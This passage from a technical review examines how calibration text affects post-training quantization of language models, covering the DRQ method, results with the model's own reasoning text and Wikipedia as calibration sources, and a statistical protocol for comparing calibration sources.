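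In the two-weight example, GPTQ's lead is 0.608 − 0.088 = 0.52. If *C* is the identity matrix and the pattern is (1, −1), scaled to length 1, GPTQ's squared error on the pattern is (−0.4 − 0.6)²/2 = 0.5 and RTN's is 0, so the inequality fails once α exceeds 0.52/0.5 = 1.04. The worst pattern for GPTQ is slightly different and lowers this limit to about 1.02. The mean squares of the two inputs add up to 2 in calibration, so the ranking can reverse when new text adds about half that amount.

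This theorem does not cover the change in correlation from 0.9 to −0.9, because that change removes activity in which the inputs agree as well as adding activity in which they differ. The theorem also compares only a layer's losses, so it does not establish which matrix gives the model a lower perplexity.

### Rounding for the worst permitted text

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, distributionally robust quantization (DRQ), looks for the codes whose worst loss over all permitted changes is smallest. That worst loss has a simple form:

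$$\mathcal{L}(Q) + \alpha \max_{u^\top C u = 1} \lVert (Q-W)u \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss, and the second is the largest squared error on any single pattern. DRQ uses *C* = (1 − β)*H* + β*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. Increases in patterns that were weak in the calibration data then use little of the budget, so DRQ guards against larger increases in those patterns.

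For a single row of weights with β = 1, the second term is α times the squared weight error, the same penalty that GPTQ's damping adds. In the two-weight example, DRQ would switch from GPTQ's choice to RTN's at α = 2.6, the same value that damping required. For a matrix with many rows, DRQ differs from damping because it penalizes only errors in the worst direction, while damping penalizes errors in all directions.

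DRQ starts from a finished model and keeps its scales and zero points. For each matrix it works as follows:

1. Find the pattern *u* on which the current codes do worst.
2. In each row, look for a change to one or two codes that lowers the combined loss for that pattern.
3. Apply the most useful of these changes and find the worst pattern again, since it may have moved.
4. Keep the new codes only if the worst-case loss has fallen and the ordinary loss has risen by no more than 3% for GPTQ models, or 1% for others.

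It repeats this up to three times. At 3 bits, the whole process took between two and six minutes for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the refined model runs at the same speed as before. The table shows the gain in average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, in percentage points:

| Model | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit | AWQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.66 | +0.16 | +1.18 | +0.43 |
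| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.70 | +0.52 | +4.41 | +0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.89 | +0.13 | +1.02 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.33 | +0.14 | +0.36 | +0.21 |

Most of the 4-bit gains are individually small enough to be due to chance, but all eight are positive. For the three small GPTQ models, the gains reverse more than half of the damage from quantization.

The 4.41-point gain came from using DRQ to repair an unusually bad copy, the 3-bit GPTQ model whose perplexity on C4 had nearly doubled. DRQ lowered that perplexity from 30.34 to 22.11, but the repaired model scored 60.24%, below the 61.69% of the AWQ copy without any repair. ParoQuant, a newer method that rotates pairs of channels before rounding, scored 62.97% on its own. At 3 bits, starting with a better method helped more than repairing a model made with a weaker one.

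Some of the benefit may also come from tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose α and β using 64 passages from the Pile, so a second source of text influenced the result. The choice mattered less for GPTQ than for AWQ. On the 3-bit 3B model, 17 of 20 settings improved accuracy and both perplexities with GPTQ, compared with 11 of 20 with AWQ. Tuning GPTQ's damping on the same passages would show how much the worst-case search adds.

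All of these gains are in perplexity or on multiple-choice tests. None of the tests involves writing code or reasoning at length. In small models, 4-bit weights have tended to hurt answers that require written-out steps more than multiple-choice answers. DRQ could recover either more or less of the lost accuracy on these longer tasks.

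## What changes when the calibration text is replaced

Researchers usually calibrate on Wikipedia articles or general web text. To find out whether such text suits a reasoning model, Liu and colleagues quantized the distilled Qwen 1.5B model to 3 bits twice with each method, changing only the calibration text. One copy used Wikipedia articles. The other used solutions that the model itself had written to problems from Numina-Math-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems. These are the scores in percent:

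| Benchmark | BF16 | GPTQ, Wikipedia | GPTQ, own solutions | AWQ, Wikipedia | AWQ, own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | 21.67 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| MATH-500 | 84.40 | 49.40 | 71.60 | 54.40 | 60.20 |
| GSM8K | 84.61 | 57.54 | 75.66 | 68.39 | 71.27 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.87 | 27.27 | 23.74 | 31.82 | 28.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.04 | 3.73 | 9.33 | 3.36 | 6.72 |
| Average | 48.72 | 28.25 | 38.07 | 32.76 | 34.56 |

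Replacing Wikipedia with the model's own solutions as calibration text raised GPTQ's average by 9.8 points, about seven standard errors. AWQ's average rose by 1.8, which could be chance. This fits GPTQ's heavier reliance on the calibration text. The change also reverses the methods' ranking, since GPTQ trails AWQ by 4.5 points with Wikipedia and leads by 3.5 with the model's own solutions.

The gain extended to programming. On LiveCodeBench, the GPTQ copy calibrated on mathematical solutions solved 25 of 268 problems, while the copy calibrated on Wikipedia solved 10. Long written reasoning in the calibration text may therefore matter more than the text's subject. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell, but they are close to the 25% that guessing would give.

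Each score comes from one quantized copy. Lotfi and colleagues measured almost the same 3-bit GPTQ loss when they calibrated on this model's own solutions, but there is no similar second run for the Wikipedia result.

Lian and colleagues found an even larger effect in Qwen3-4B, again with 3-bit GPTQ. Calibrating on the model's own mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia text raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average reasoning length from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Of the five sources they tried, the model's reasoning on mathematics and on competitive programming gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than Wikipedia, C4 or UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations.

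It may also matter which model wrote the reasoning. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tested this at 1.58 bits, where each weight can take only three values. In all five columns of results, calibrating on the model's own reasoning gave scores 1.8 to 3.3 times as high as calibrating on a stronger model's reasoning. The advantage of the model's own reasoning over general text was largest at 1.58 and 2 bits, which suggests that this advantage shrinks as precision rises.

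### The evidence at 4 bits

Neither Liu et al. nor Lian et al. published the same comparison at 4 bits. Lian et al. calibrated their 4-bit GPTQ models on mathematical reasoning, so the small accuracy loss they measured does not show how large the loss would have been with Wikipedia text.

At 3 bits, calibrating on Wikipedia text nearly doubled GPTQ's loss on the 1.5B model, from 10.65 points to 20.47. A rough guess is that it would also double the 4-bit loss of 2.13 points, lowering the average by about 2 more points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a single run could easily miss a drop of that size.

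The most careful 4-bit comparison, *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026), uses shorter tasks. It covers six models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks, most of them multiple-choice. It compares calibration on general text from the Pile with calibration on a mixture of 128 Pile documents and 80 documents built from the training questions of tasks that 2-bit quantization had damaged most, using four draws of each calibration set. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the mixture instead of Pile text alone.

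| Method | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | −0.07 | +0.23 | −0.44 |
| AWQ | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| OmniQuant | −0.08 | −0.05 | +1.78 |
| SignRound V2 | +0.01 | +0.36 | +1.83 |

OmniQuant adjusts its clipping limits in repeated small steps to fit the calibration data, and SignRound V2 does the same with its rounding and scales. At 2 bits, both methods still produced working models, although OmniQuant's figure leaves out one that failed. The GPTQ and AWQ copies were too damaged at 2 bits for better calibration text to help.

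At 4 bits, the quantized copies had lost only about a point on these tasks, which left little for any calibration text to recover. But the number of bits can't fully explain such small changes, because GPTQ gained only 0.23 points here at 3 bits, compared with 9.8 for the distilled 1.5B model. The two experiments also used different models and tests, and Jiang and colleagues kept general text in the mixture, while Liu and colleagues replaced all of it. The 4-bit result is good evidence about short answers, but it doesn't establish whether the calibration text matters for long reasoning or code.

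One 4-bit comparison does include written solutions. *LFQ* (2026) proposes a different objective for quantizing a model's final block of layers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a method called FlexRound, calibrating that block on C4 instead of Wikipedia text raised the MATH-500 score from 73.0% to 73.4%, or two problems out of 500. Both texts are general, and the swap affects only one block, so the similar scores are weak evidence of what would happen if reasoning text replaced Wikipedia throughout the model.

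### How much does the sample matter?

Two earlier studies appear to disagree about how sensitive quantized models are to their calibration data. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) compressed nine models with 6.7 to 33 billion parameters. They drew ten separate samples of text from each of five sources, including web pages, news and Wikipedia. They concluded that the choice of calibration data can substantially affect performance.

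Their widest variation came from pruning, which sets some weights to zero, in this case half of them. For each model, they averaged accuracy over a set of short tasks and compared the best and worst of the 50 calibration sets:

| Method | Type of compression | Gap between best and worst set, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SpQR | 4-bit, with outlier weights at higher precision | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4-bit | 0.9 to 1.6 |
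| Wanda | Pruning | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 2.4 to 4.8 |

The gap between the best and worst of the 50 sets comes mostly from random variation between samples, and the choice among the five sources added very little. Fifty random draws from a bell curve typically span about 4.5 standard deviations. GPTQ copies calibrated on different samples from the same source mostly had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, which alone would produce a gap of 0.9 to 1.8 points. For LLaMA-7B, the averages for the five sources ranged only from 63.1% to 63.3%.

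Perplexity did differ between sources. The GPTQ copies of LLaMA-7B calibrated on Wikipedia averaged a perplexity of 5.85 on other Wikipedia text, compared with 5.90 or 5.91 for copies calibrated on the other four sources. The standard deviations were only 0.01 to 0.02, so the difference is real. But the copies calibrated on Wikipedia were no better than the others at answering questions.

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) used much stranger calibration text in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, including a set of random punctuation marks. Calibrating 4-bit GPTQ on this set badly damaged OPT-6.7B, an older model, but made no noticeable difference to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. Even calibrating on the test questions and answers from two benchmarks produced no statistically significant improvement on those benchmarks.

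Paglieri and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in the models' activations. In OPT, the largest activations changed considerably from one language to another, while in the newer models they followed much the same pattern. If two texts produce similar activations, GPTQ gets a similar matrix *H* from both. The researchers suspect that OPT's extreme activations come from its training in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than BF16.

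The two studies' results are compatible. Paglieri and colleagues point out that most of the differences Williams and Aletras reported are within two standard deviations. Williams and Aletras used only ordinary English text, so they would not have seen the failures that punctuation caused in OPT. Both studies found small effects in newer 7B models with 4-bit GPTQ on short English tasks.

The large effects in reasoning models don't contradict them either. Those came from 3-bit copies, and a long solution is easier to divert than a multiple-choice answer. Varying the number of bits and the answer length separately in the same model could show how much each contributes.

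### Does matching the test help?

Calibrating on text like the test does not always give the best score, although it should if calibration mismatch causes the damage. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) tried different pairings of calibration and test sets in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs*. On BOSS, a collection of English tasks with several datasets per task, the matching dataset was often not the best choice. For example, 4-bit GPTQ copies of Llama-2-7B scored 27.1% on AdversarialQA, a reading test, when calibrated on questions from AdversarialQA, and 28.0% to 30.4% when calibrated on three other reading datasets.

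Some of the differences on BOSS are as large as 70 points, but they often involve scores near zero. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised some of these scores to between 80% and 90%, so those copies could evidently do the task but had not given the answer in the required form.

Their Chinese experiments give a cleaner comparison. They quantized Baichuan2-7B-Base using questions from one of two exam collections, C-EVAL and CMMLU, and tested each copy on both. They did this for the humanities, social sciences and STEM, with and without examples in the prompt, which makes twelve comparisons for each method. At 4 bits, their scores work out as follows:

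| Method | Matching text better | Equal | Other text better | Average advantage of matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| SpQR | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.3 points |
| AWQ | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.0 points |

Every copy was tested on both collections, which cancels out any effect of one calibration text being better overall. GPTQ's advantage therefore suggests a small benefit from matching the calibration text to the test. AWQ shows no such benefit, which is consistent with its smaller dependence on the calibration text. However, each method had only two calibration sets per subject group, and the sampling was not repeated. The calibration questions for CMMLU also came from its test set, which may have favoured matching.

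Liu, Meng and colleagues found no clear pattern when they calibrated on one C-EVAL subject and tested on another. The 4-bit GPTQ copies scored 38.8% on social science after calibration on humanities questions, 38.9% after calibration on STEM questions, and 36.9% after calibration on social science questions.

Gong, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMC*, compared calibration and test text in a simpler way, by how often each token occurs. They calibrated 3-bit copies of Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With GPTQ, perplexity was 6.33 after calibration on the Pile and 6.13 after calibration on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sample's token frequencies were also much closer to those of the test text, and Gong and colleagues recommend choosing calibration data by this measure.

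Another of their experiments suggests that token frequencies are not the main reason. They shuffled the tokens within each Wikipedia passage, which leaves the frequencies unchanged. GPTQ's perplexity rose by 0.57, nearly three times the increase from using the Pile, while AWQ's rose by only 0.16. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the same tokens can produce quite different activations when shuffled.

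Jiang and colleagues also examined which features of task text help, using SignRound V2 at 2 bits. On five models, their mixture raised average accuracy by 1.60 points. The gain was still 1.44 points when they marked a wrong answer as correct in the calibration questions, and 0.88 when they marked no answer, so it did not come only from the right answers. Accuracy rose by 3.86 points on the three tasks they had used to choose the text, but by only 0.20 on five tasks whose training questions were not in the mixture.

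### Keeping close decisions the same

A user may care more about a quantized model making the same decisions as the original than about its average accuracy. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, chose calibration text for this purpose. They scored each candidate question by how undecided the unquantized model was:

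$$b(x) = 1 - \big(p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\big)$$

Here *p*₍₁₎ and *p*₍₂₎ are the two highest probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Probabilities of 51% and 49% give a score of 0.98, while 95% and 5% give 0.10. The calibration set combined high-scoring questions with either general text or random questions.

In this test, 4-bit GPTQ copies of eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters had to decide whether a passage from SQuAD2 contained the answer to a question. The last column shows how much the share of questions each copy called answerable differed from the original model's share.

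| Calibration text | Same decision as the unquantized model | Average shift in the share called answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random questions and answers | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| 50% close decisions | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| 75% close decisions | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% close decisions | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

Switching from Wikipedia to the 75% mixture prevented about two fifths of the changed decisions, which is a large effect for small models at 4 bits. Random questions and answers achieved most of that improvement, so using question-answering text seems to matter more than selecting the closest decisions. The uneven results for 50%, 75% and 100% make it doubtful that 75% is the best proportion.

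The same mixture did worse than two alternatives on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It kept 81.8% of the original decisions, compared with 83.6% for randomly chosen task text and 86.4% for calibration-free NF4. Across 72 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell below the original in 81% of cases with the 75% mixture and in 76% with Wikipedia. A calibration set can therefore preserve one kind of decision without making the model more accurate overall.

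### Amount, length, language and chat formatting

More calibration text helps only up to a point. When Williams and Aletras calibrated 4-bit GPTQ copies of LLaMA-7B on a single 2,048-token passage, the average perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.13. With 128 passages it was 5.90, compared with 5.68 for the unquantized model. With SpQR, another quantization method, perplexity stayed at about 5.74 however many passages were used. Accuracy on short tasks levelled off after a few passages.

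Passage length can also be varied separately from the choice of text. A reasoning model may write 30,000 tokens after calibration on passages of 2,048. Liu and colleagues tested different lengths on the distilled 1.5B model using FlatQuant, with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits. Average accuracy was 32.5% with 2,000-token passages, 38.4% with 4,000 and 43.0% with 8,000. Part of the gain may come from the amount of text, because the longest passages provided four times as much as the shortest if the number of passages stayed the same.

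They explain that the position encoding spreads the very large constants in this model's cache across channels differently at each position, so settings learned on short passages fail later in the text. W4A16 avoids this failure because it leaves the cache at 16 bits. *RECAP*, which also quantizes activations and the cache, calibrates on stretches of the model's own reasoning up to 16,000 tokens long. It remains open whether longer passages help when only the weights are at 4 bits.

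The language of the calibration text has mattered little in newer models. Paglieri and colleagues calibrated on translations of the same sentences into many languages, then tested in English. OPT-6.7B degraded badly with most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, under both GPTQ and AWQ, but the newer models hardly changed. In Marie and Fujita's translation tests, switching the calibration text from English to Bengali also made hardly any difference. Neither result covers long answers in the calibration language.

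There is less evidence on chat formatting. Chat models receive conversations with special markers around each turn, and ordinary web text has no such markers. UltraChat was among the weaker sources of calibration text that Lian and colleagues tested, but it differs from mathematical reasoning text in subject, length and style as well as format. A proper test would calibrate on the same conversations with and without the markers.

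### A test for a particular use

Because the effect depends on the model, the method and the task, someone with a specific use in mind can learn more from a direct test than from a general ranking of calibration texts. The test takes six steps:

1. Fix the model, quantization method, number of bits, group size and software. Include the 16-bit model and a copy made without calibration data, such as HQQ, for comparison.
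2. Choose two or three sources, for example general web text, the model's own answers to typical prompts, and an equal mixture of the two. Keep the number of tokens and the passage length the same.
3. Remove anything from the calibration text that also appears in the test. Jiang and colleagues used separate training questions and still found matches with the test questions.
4. Draw at least four samples from each source and make a quantized copy from each.
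5. Run every copy on the same questions from the intended task, with the same prompts, sampling settings and token limit. For a reasoning model, record the length of the answers too.
6. Choose the best source on one half of the questions and measure its advantage on the other half. Otherwise, picking the winner will exaggerate the gain.

To compare sources A and B, average each question's score over the copies from A and over those from B, then subtract. If *d*ᵢ is the difference on question *i*, *s*_d the standard deviation of these differences and *n* the number of questions, the estimated gain and its standard error are

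$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{questions}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 500 questions and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 1.1 points, so a gain of less than about 2.2 points would be inconclusive.

That calculation treats the copies as fixed, but another sample of text would produce different ones. With *R* copies per source, whose overall scores have standard deviations *s*_A and *s*_B, the uncertainty from the samples is

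$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{samples}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{R}}$$

If scores vary by 0.3 points between copies, as they did for 4-bit GPTQ on short tasks, using four copies per source reduces the resulting error in the gain to 0.2 points. If they vary by 3 points, the error is 2.1 points, and more copies would be worth making before adding questions. This error overlaps with the error from the choice of questions, because copies also differ in which questions they get right. A bootstrap accounts for both by repeatedly resampling the questions and copies with replacement and recalculating the gain. The middle 95% of those gains gives a range for the true gain, though with only four copies per source the range will be somewhat too narrow.
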